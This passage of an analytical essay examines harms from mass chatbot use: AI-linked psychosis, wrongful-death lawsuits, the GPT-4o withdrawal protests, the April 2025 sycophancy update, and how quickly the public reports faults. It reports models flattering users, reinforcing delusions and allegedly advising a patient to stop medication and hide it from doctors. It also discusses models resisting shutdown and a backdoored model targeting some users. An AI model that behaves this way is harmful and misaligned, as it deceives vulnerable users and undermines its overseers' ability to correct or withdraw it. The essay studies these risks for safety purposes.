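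Each person averaged about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a small number of very long ones contained much of the material. A conversation picked at random would usually be short and might show little wrong. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* similarly finds that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point and tends to build over days or weeks. When one serious harm is spread over 250 conversations, a rate per conversation is useful for adding up totals but does little to explain how the harm happened.

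Self-selected cases cannot show how common delusional spirals are. Moore and colleagues left out transcripts without signs of delusion, so every remaining participant had them. They also had no transcripts from equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter those users just as often, sycophancy might still be a cause, but something else must explain why only some users become deluded. Four fifths of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, so the study mostly describes a chatbot that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

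### Deaths, violence and lawsuits

Lawsuits have made the most serious cases public. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of the product. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother filed another suit in 2026 over her daughter's death.

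On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. According to the complaint, he had no history of mental health problems. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

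Some of the victims never used the chatbot. One suit alleges that ChatGPT worsened the mental health crisis of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. In another, the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to detect the threat in the accused man's messages. In North Carolina, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

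A lawsuit filed on 27 October 2026 closely resembles the earlier example of a reader who stops taking a medicine. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports her parents' allegation that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her seizure medicine and to keep this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI contests them.

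If the allegations are true, the link between conversation and harm is easier to trace here than in most cases of psychosis. The transcript would show the advice, and the medical examiner recorded the death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A court could still ask whether she would have stopped the medicine anyway or might have died while taking it. The alleged advice to hide the change also matters because her doctors were the people most likely to have prevented it.

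Black Enterprise, citing Reuters, adds that eight states have sued separately over harm to users. The number of lawsuits depends on who finds a lawyer and which transcripts survive, so it can't be turned into a rate of harm. News coverage has a similar bias. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. That may reflect a real danger to young people or just which stories journalists cover.

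Counting deaths also cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the overall number of suicides. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change would mean about 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year, which is far too small a difference to detect from a list of lawsuits.

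### The estimates side by side

The next table converts each estimate to a yearly number per billion users. The last two rows, OpenAI's figure for users and Anthropic's for conversations, measure something quite different from the other rows.

| Population | Period | What counts as a case | Rate | Per billion users a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Any possible harm in a doctor's notes | 1 in 1,400 patients | About 10,000 |
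| 215,712 Vanderbilt mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 1 in 7,700 patients | About 1,500 |
| 623,400 people close to blog readers (assumed) | About a year, to 2025 | Signs of AI psychosis, loosely defined | 1 in 10,000 people | 100,000 |
| The same | The same | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | 1 in 100,000 people | 10,000 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | One week, 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% of users | 700,000 to 36 million |
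| Claude.ai conversations | One week, December 2025 | Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations | 14 million conversations |

The conversions are rough. Psychiatric patients are not typical users, so the Danish row spreads the 38 cases over the region's 1.4 million residents and 2.8 years. Many residents didn't use a chatbot, and if only a third did, the figure would be 30,000. The Vanderbilt row assumes that 4% of users are psychiatric patients, about the same as their share of residents in the Danish region. The Claude row assumes 30 conversations per user per year.

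The Danish rate is about five times the Vanderbilt rate, mostly because the Danish researchers counted several kinds of harm. The 11 Danish cases of worsened delusions come to about 1 in 4,900 patients, or 1.6 times the Vanderbilt rate. That difference could be due to chance with so few cases.

The Danish figure of 38 in 54,000 psychiatric patients over nearly three years is 0.07%. OpenAI's figure for the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence. Most of the harms in the Danish figure did not involve delusions, and OpenAI's figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot.

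Friends report far more cases than doctors' notes contain, even allowing for differences in definition. Suppose one affected person in four sees a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists mention a chatbot in their notes for one in five of those patients. A search of the notes would then find only 1 case in 20, and 10,000 recorded cases would mean 200,000 actual ones. Nobody has measured either share, so the true multiplier could be much smaller or larger. The clinical and survey figures also come largely from the years of GPT-4o and earlier models, and the newest models reinforced delusions much less often in simulated conversations.

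If each user has 30 conversations a year, Alexander's two estimates come to 1 case in 300,000 conversations on the loose definition and 1 in 3 million on the strict one. Both are below the illustrative rate of 1 successful influence in 100,000. But the estimates cover only one kind of harm, and only cases severe enough for somebody else to notice. Most people who lose money or a friendship after bad advice won't appear in any of these studies.

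### What a causal estimate would need

Many people become psychotic every year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Epidemiologists commonly estimate about 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a billion chatbot users would include 250,000 new cases a year, or about 4,800 a week, even if chatbots were harmless. Some of those people will have spent the weeks before their first episode talking to a chatbot.

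If chatbots caused psychosis in another 1 person in 100,000, the yearly total would rise by 4%. In the Danish region, that would mean 14 cases on top of about 350. Doctors would not notice, because random variation alone could move the yearly number by about 37 in either direction. If the loose estimate of 1 in 10,000 consisted entirely of new psychosis, the total would rise by 40%, which doctors probably would notice. Torous never saw a wave of patients, which is some evidence against a rise that large. This absence is compatible with Alexander's own breakdown of the estimate, in which many people had already been psychotic or had only become eccentric.

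*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence, finds that no individual case has established a causal link. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's psychiatrists, describes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make a coming illness start sooner or become more severe. He and his colleagues plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether heavy use began before the first symptoms.

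To test whether chatbot use causes psychosis, a study also needs people who did not become ill. Researchers could ask patients in a first episode of psychosis, and similar people without psychosis, how much they had used chatbots. If 10% of healthy people are heavy users and heavy use doubles the risk, about 18% of the patients would be heavy users. A study with around 280 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would have to measure use well before the first symptoms, because early symptoms such as sleeplessness and suspicion can themselves lead people to use chatbots more.

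Random assignment would deal with that problem. In the trial suggested earlier, which compares an old model with a new one, the provider could link consenting users to their medical records and count new cases of psychosis instead of signs of it in their chats. Detecting a difference of 1 in 100,000 would take about 40 million people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users, but it would be hard to get tens of millions of them to share their medical records.

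The withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026 allows a cheaper test. Researchers could compare how psychiatric admissions changed after that date among its heavy users and among heavy users of other models. A fall only among the GPT-4o users would suggest that the model had been doing harm. A rise would be harder to interpret, because some of them may have been grieving for the chatbot.

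## What a persuaded reader can do

When a user develops delusions or stops taking medication, the harm falls mostly on them and the people close to them. Whether the most susceptible of a billion readers could do as much damage as a persuaded gatekeeper depends on what those readers have access to.

### Limits on the damage

Most people could do little harm to strangers even if a chatbot persuaded them to try, because they have no laboratory, administrator's password or troops. Organizations that give people access to such things often require a colleague's agreement before anyone can use them for something drastic.

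The most easily influenced people may also be the least likely to hold positions that would let them cause a disaster alone. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is very easily influenced and 1 in 100,000 holds such a position. If the two traits are unrelated, 12 users have both. If easily influenced people are a tenth as likely as others to hold such a position, about one user has both, and if they are a hundredth as likely, probably none does.

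In *Manipulating minds*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer examined whether anyone could use language models to cause psychosis on purpose. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, they concluded that most reported cases involve people with earlier mental health conditions, and that the problem is unlikely to affect key national security roles in the near term. They worry more about targeted manipulation, and about future systems that influence people in high-risk positions.

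Acute psychosis also makes a large plan harder to carry out. Someone who has stopped sleeping and believes a dead relative is sending messages will find it hard to deceive colleagues for months. Even people who stay well often reveal their new beliefs, as Blake Lemoine did when he went to a newspaper.

A reader can be persuaded without becoming ill. Among people with no known risk factor in Scott Alexander's survey, more had become eccentric than fully psychotic. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an account of hundreds of Reddit users who promoted the "awakened" personalities of their chatbots, also describes psychosis as the exception. Drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among these users, but some were successful developers. For large harms, the reader to worry about is probably someone who holds one very wrong belief but can still do their job.

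The invented figures above also leave out most of the 12,000 people who would have access. The phishing trials suggest that ordinary careful people sometimes give in.

### Chatbots in legislatures

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Unless people with unusual access avoid chatbots, many of them must be users too. Legislators are the easiest of this group to study because so much of their writing is public.

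*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that both chambers of the US Congress allow members and staff to use several chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use. Staff draft speeches and amendments with chatbots, and one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. House rules forbid staff to enter constituents' details or let a chatbot finalise legislation. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them.

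A congresswoman's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". Evidently nobody read the summary closely before it entered the public record.

Drafting is different from taking advice. A press secretary who asks for a news release can read it before sending it. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama, and compares it to talking to an expert. He says he can't know whether the answers are entirely correct, but that they put him on the right path. A driver can't check the answers, so this is much closer to what the early writers had in mind. Copilot's refusal to criticise parties or politicians would not help here, because a misleading answer about health insurance need not mention either.

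Other legislatures look similar:

- Researchers ran a detector over 4,200 motions submitted to the UK Parliament since 2022. According to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026), the share with AI-assisted text rose from 3.5% to 15%, and no MP had disclosed it.
- In Sweden's parliament, at least 10% of the texts from 2025–26 had an AI-generated paragraph.
- Kansas has no restrictions on lawmakers' use of chatbots. Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) describes a representative who used one to help write his remarks about AI.
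- The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) concludes that members and staff in many parliaments use commercial tools informally, ahead of any rules.

The British figures are probably a little high. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so many of the earliest flags may be false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 3.5% of human-written motions, the true share in 2026 is about 12%.

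Much of this writing has little effect on anyone. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* estimates that AI largely wrote 26% of "extensions of remarks", a part of the record full of congratulations and commendations, but only 3% of floor speeches. None of these figures shows that a chatbot changed a legislator's mind, let alone for the worse.

AI conversations with people in power are common. If 3,000 House staff each have one per working day, that makes 750,000 a year. If those readers had a gatekeeper's power, only 1,000 conversations would be needed to match the gatekeeper's risk. But a congressional aide has far less power than a gatekeeper, and even a member has only one of 435 votes in the House.

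Requiring many votes protects well against one persuaded member, but much less well against a slight push on every member. If each of the 435 members independently has a 48% chance of supporting a bill, it has about a 20% chance of getting the 218 votes it needs. If the same chatbot raises everyone's chance to 53%, the bill passes about 90% of the time, though hardly any member has noticeably changed their mind. Party loyalty makes real votes far less sensitive than this, but members do consult the same few AI products.

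People can also vote on a proposal without knowing where it came from. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, secretly had ChatGPT draft a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. Unbias the News reports that the council passed it unanimously, and he revealed the experiment only after it had become law. The law sounds sensible, so its passage is no evidence that the council would have missed a harmful one.

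### Executives and AI company staff

Comparable figures for company executives are hard to find. One personal account is Tan's *Surviving AI Psychosis*. Tan, a technology founder, had studied people's attachment to AI and still became psychotic. He writes that he should have known more about the dangers than the average person, but did not.

Employees of AI companies have access most like the gatekeeper's. Some can copy a model, change its training or argue for its release. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, worries that one of them could become attached to an AI personality and try to smuggle it out or spread it. He adds that this would be worst if the person were a leader, but serious if it were anyone with access.

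There is little public evidence, and it is mixed. Lemoine worked at an AI company and took his chatbot's side. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that a member of OpenAI's technical staff known as Roon posted in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. Employees who had grown fond of the model would have had less reason to say so publicly.

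### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the main example of users changing what happens to a model. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and by Wu's count it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period, although ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

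The protest began within hours. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some people complained the change had broken their routines, and others announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that described how GPT-4o had helped the poster through anxiety and depression.

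OpenAI gave way almost at once. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

The dispute continued in late September, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes a live session with Altman in October that was dominated by questions about GPT-4o. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want.

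On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports another reason: OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

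More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and posts under the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the retirement date. This time the company went ahead with the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer interface, which still offered the model.

It is unclear how many people 0.1% was. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, but that looks low for a service that had about 900 million weekly users at the time. The same share of weekly users would be 900,000. The 0.1% figure also understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If about one user in twelve paid then, as now, 0.1% of all users is about 1.2% of those who could choose it.

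Far fewer people campaigned in public. Wu found 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. That is about 1 account for every 110,000 weekly users at the time of the first removal. The count leaves out Reddit, replies and private complaints, so the number of protesters was higher.

None of these people had a gatekeeper's access. They could post, sign and cancel, and OpenAI's leaders decided how to respond. Even so, the model stayed available for another 190 days, until the day after the epilepsy patient Bowen Wan died.

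### Users acting for a model, or customers wanting a product

In Demski's account, GPT-4o had rewritten ordinary people's priorities, and when OpenAI shut it down, those people got it back online. He saw this as something close to a gatekeeper's failure. Other models had resisted shutdown in experiments, but GPT-4o had managed to do so in real life, through its users.

When critics objected, he agreed that he had blurred the difference between a model planning its own survival and people liking a flattering model enough to fight for it. He supposed that GPT-4o was mostly the second case. He still thought it mattered that a model had been able to affect people this way, because a later model with its own goals could use the same ability, and so could someone who trained a flattering model as a weapon.

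The effect could be dangerous even if no model ever plans anything. If companies tend to keep the models that users fight for, they will gradually select models that are good at getting users to fight for them. A sycophantic model will also help its user with whatever they want, including a petition to save it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares successive GPT models, mentions a similar warning from another researcher and interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. The chatbot had a more active role in the cases described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, often writing most of the text as users published manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and spread prompts meant to "awaken" the same personality elsewhere. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of such cases led to a project. That is probably too high for users in general,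 because people with a project to promote are more likely to post.

A simpler explanation is that a company withdrew a product without warning and its customers wanted it back. This fits OpenAI's explanation that it had heard from subscribers who needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and who preferred GPT-4o's style.

Users gave a mixture of reasons. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sort the posts, and 22,879 of them gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count under two headings:

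| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support with work, study or other tasks | 11% |

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) looked at the first nine days and found more attachment. About 27% of 1,482 English posts expressed it, while 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories, but about two thirds of those that fitted any expressed attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, though, and people who post about a loss may exaggerate it.

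Lai also found that posts about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to mention grief or betrayal. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", mentioned rights. People often resist losing a choice, whatever the product, so these findings fit the customer reading. The #keep4o movement said in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that its resistance went beyond "typical consumer dissatisfaction", though its complaint was about broken promises.

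Attachment alone doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because people can love something that is good for them. One user told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. If he was right, his wish to keep it was reasonable, and his protest does not count as a case of successful influence.

The outcome slightly favours the customer reading, because a company weighing lost revenue would behave in much the same way. OpenAI reversed the first removal within about a day, after the removal had upset subscribers across its whole service. It did not give in to a louder campaign later, when few people used the model.

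Three kinds of evidence could help to tell the readings apart. Chat logs would show whether users or GPT-4o first suggested a campaign. If GPT-4o drew many more protests per regular user than the other models OpenAI removed on the same day, its behaviour probably mattered, beyond the loss of a familiar tool. Researchers could also ask former users, a year later, whether they still want it back. Continued regret would suggest they had lost something valuable, while relief would suggest the attachment had been bad for them.

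An experiment could test whether GPT-4o favoured itself. Simulated users would tell it that a company was about to withdraw GPT-4o, a rival's chatbot or a favourite video game. Demski's reading would look much stronger if the model encouraged more protest over its own withdrawal than over the other two, while equal encouragement would mean it was only being agreeable. Outside researchers can't run this test properly, because OpenAI removed the last ChatGPT version of the model from its developer interface four days after the retirement. Wu notes that the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024.

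### Many people with little access

On either reading, a few thousand people with no special access helped change a large company's decision. In the illustrative example, a chatbot influences readers 365,000 times a year. If each time involved a different person and 2% of them joined one campaign, the campaign would have 7,300 members, more than the number of accounts that posted in support of GPT-4o.

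Ordinarily, though, persuaded readers do unrelated things, such as quarrelling with a sister or inventing a theory of gravity. Their efforts would add up only if the model pushed them all the same way, because of a shared fault or an instruction from someone who controlled it. Even then, they would be best at applying pressure openly, which gives everyone else time to respond. Secret work would be much harder, since the model would have to coordinate favours across thousands of separate conversations without anyone mentioning them.

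### Agents that act without a reader

People are also giving software the access they have themselves. One Republican aide told the *Washington Post* that Claude runs his office's communications budget and that he hardly has to touch the figures any more. A model in that position can make a damaging mistake without first persuading him of anything.

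## What mass use reveals that a gatekeeper would not

An aide who no longer checks Claude's budget figures will be slow to notice a mistake in them. Another customer might spot the same kind of mistake within a day and complain, and Anthropic could then fix it for everyone. In the earlier arithmetic, each extra reader only added another chance of failure, but readers also find faults. A fault that appears in 1 conversation in 100,000 would come up 1,000 times a day among the public, while a gatekeeper who has 1,000 conversations a year would take a century, on average, to see it once.

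### The case for releasing models early

OpenAI has argued for iterative deployment since before ChatGPT. It gave outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that misuse over the next two years often differed from what the company had feared most. A gatekeeper's briefing would presumably have covered the kinds of misuse the company feared.

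OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory, because it can't predict every way people will use or abuse a model. Users can also help fix errors, as they did when OpenAI used their reports of wrong ChatGPT answers to make GPT-4 more accurate.

The argument also depends on releasing less powerful systems first. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposes this to avoid situations where there is only "one shot to get it right". The gatekeeper is in that situation, since a wrong decision to release the AI may be irreversible. If a weak model reaches the public first, its faults do limited damage, and governments and users have time to adapt.

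OpenAI gives its fullest statement of this view in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI. In that case, it could have done little except practise extreme caution on weak systems. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If progress is continuous in this way, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

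### Objections to learning in public

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported several objections to that statement, including one from Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Trager said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future models would differ so little. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, years of experience with the predecessor may reveal nothing about the new danger.

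Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the company's account of its slow release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had cited the release as an example of caution from the days when it expected a sudden jump. Brundage, who took part in the release, said it was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He feared that the new account put the burden of proof on people with worries, treating them as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A company that reasons this way will keep releasing models until it has that evidence, which may come from a disaster.

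Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Unlike patients in a drug trial, most chatbot users have not knowingly agreed to take part in an experiment, and the people around them never had the choice.

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, is more sympathetic. Mowshowitz thinks releasing models has helped safety on balance so far, though he suspects the real motive is commercial and only happens to coincide with safety. His condition is that OpenAI must use what it learns partly to decide when to stop. Releasing a model because you are unsure whether it is safe makes little sense if you can't withdraw it afterwards. He adds that the release of ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on AI, which no amount of user feedback could reverse.

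OpenAI partly accepts this. It says in both of its statements that the balance could change, and in the later one it mentions testing future models in secure settings or limiting them to trusted users. It doesn't say in either statement what evidence would trigger the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented test of these arguments is the April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one stage of training, a chat model writes replies and learns to produce more of the kinds that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was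 that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then checked the new version in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

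The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that flattered sincere users could pass them. OpenAI launched the model because its metrics were good, despite a few experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users soon posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked the chatbot for affirmations in praise of hunger, which it supplied. This user was doing a safety tester's work, with a test that OpenAI's own process had apparently lacked.

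By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an account from the same week, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

Even a fast correction can come after a lot of harm when a model has hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If they talked to it as often as the earlier estimate assumes, they had nearly 190 million conversations in the three days before the Sunday fix. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000, about 1,900 of those would have ended in successful influence.

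The software developer Simon Willison had thought the short account lacked detail. In *2nd May 2025* he compared OpenAI's longer account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. In that account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

### What the testers and the public each noticed

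The expert testers deserve some credit. Though few, they sensed a problem before release, when acting on it would have spared everyone. But they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so their vague unease was hard to defend against data showing that users were satisfied.

The public identified the fault, although the people in the trial, who were also ordinary users, had seemed to like the new version. This may be because mass use can expose a problem that a trial's overall result hides. Suppose 55% of people prefer the new version and 1% find it appalling. In a trial with 10,000 users, the new version wins, and the 100 appalled users are counted with everyone else who preferred the old one. Among 500 million users, 5 million are appalled, and a few thousand of them posting examples is enough to start a scandal.

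People could also compare replies. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant may well believe the praise. Once others post the same praise for plans they wrote as a joke, it is no longer evidence that the plan is good. A lone gatekeeper could discover the flattery by submitting bad plans on purpose, but would have to suspect it first.

The public caught a sudden change, but people are much worse at noticing a fault that has been there all along. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update made matters worse. The rollback restored the earlier GPT-4o, so whatever that version did to vulnerable people continued. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reviewed the episode at the end of July, prompted by a recent newspaper article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Mass use can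 expose a fault in three days, as it did with the update, but nobody can say how many less noticeable faults it has left in place.

### How many people are harmed before the first report

To include detection in the formula for expected harm, let r be the share of successful influences that somebody reports, and let N now be the number of conversations a day. If each case involves a different person, Np people are harmed each day and the provider receives Npr reports. The expected wait for the first report is 1/(Npr) days, so about Np × 1/(Npr) = 1/r people are harmed before it arrives.

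If r is 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 people are harmed before anyone reports a case. Half of the time the number is below 700, but one time in 20 it is above 3,000. Neither N nor p affects it. A larger public finds the fault sooner, but just as many people are hurt first:

| Conversations a day | People harmed a day | Expected wait for a report | Harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 27 years | 1,000 |
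| 1 million | 10 | 100 days | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1 day | 1,000 |

Once the report has arrived, the size of the release does affect how many more people are harmed. If a repair takes three days, another 3,000 people are harmed at 100 million conversations a day, but only 30 at 1 million. Releasing a model to 1% of users would therefore cut the total from about 4,000 to about 1,030. This favours staged deployment, in which a company widens access step by step. Nolan notes that OpenAI's 2025 statement did not mention it. However, with only 1% of users, the first report would take more than three months to arrive. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so the next version would usually have come out before the first report on the previous one.

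One report is also rarely enough to reveal a fault. Suppose that a provider receives 100 similar complaints a day that have nothing to do with the model, from people who are ill, mistaken or joking. A new fault harms 1,000 people a day, one of whom complains. After T days there are T extra complaints, while random variation in the others is about √(100 × T). The extra complaints reach three times that variation after 900 days, by which time 900,000 people have been harmed. If victims were ten times as likely to report, this would take 9 days, and 9,000 people would be harmed. Because a tenfold improvement in reporting cuts the number of victims a hundredfold, it is unusually valuable to make complaining easy and to have someone read the complaints.

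The sycophancy of April 2025 did not have this problem because a screenshot of it was convincing by itself. Anyone could type a similar message and see the same behavior.

### Why persuaded people seldom complain

A person who gets a wrong date from a chatbot may find out and object, but someone who picks up a false belief from one usually notices nothing wrong. They may even give the conversation a thumbs-up, as in the ratings Sharma and colleagues studied.

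Complaints tend to come from someone other than the person affected. In March 2025 a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency about chatbots and delusions. The mother's complaint came a month before the sycophantic update, so a report of the more serious problem already existed when the public was laughing at the flattery.

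Those seven complaints give a rough estimate of r. If 100 million Americans used chatbots in 2025, Scott Alexander's loose estimate of 1 case in 10,000 people implies 10,000 cases, of which about 1 in 1,400 reached the agency. His strict estimate implies 1,000 cases and a reporting rate of about 1 in 140. Some people will have gone to OpenAI, a lawyer or a journalist instead, so the full rate is higher. But these were dramatic cases with frightened families. r could be far smaller for someone who quietly adopts a wrong belief about a vaccine or a business partner, and an isolated person may have no relative to complain on their behalf.

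The reporting rate, r, will probably also fall as models improve. Readers notice clumsy flattery, but they will rarely report persuasion skilled enough to leave them unsuspicious, so 1/r becomes enormous. This weakens the argument that early faults come from weaker models. Those faults are less dangerous, but they are also easier to notice, so a good record of catching them is little evidence that readers will catch later ones.

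### Harms that a rollback can and cannot fix

For additive harm, early reports can limit the total. In the illustrative example, the chatbot harms 365,000 people a year. If a single shared fault causes all the harm, one report is enough to prompt a repair, and the repair takes three days, then the total stops at about 4,000. Some of those people can recover fully, for example by correcting a false belief or returning a bad purchase. Others have lost a marriage or died, and the repair protects only people who would have been harmed later.

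With threshold harm, a single case may be enough to cause a disaster. A large public still offers some protection, because ordinary readers may encounter the fault before anyone with dangerous access does. Suppose again that 1 conversation in a million is with a person who has a gatekeeper's power, and that these people are as susceptible as everyone else. If nobody repairs the fault, it has a 31% chance of causing a disaster within a year. If the provider repairs it after 4,000 people have been harmed, the chance is about 0.4%. If the provider takes 900 days to see the pattern, the chance is 59%.

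I think this is the best argument for the public as a safeguard, and it rests on a strong assumption.

Mass use can reveal a fault only if ordinary readers encounter it. They would not, however many of them there were, if a model treated different people differently, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did, or if it had a goal that only a few readers could help it achieve.

A rollback also requires the developer to still control the model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own computers and people had used the new version for less than a week. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Users' attachment to a model also makes it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o that August, users had it back within days.

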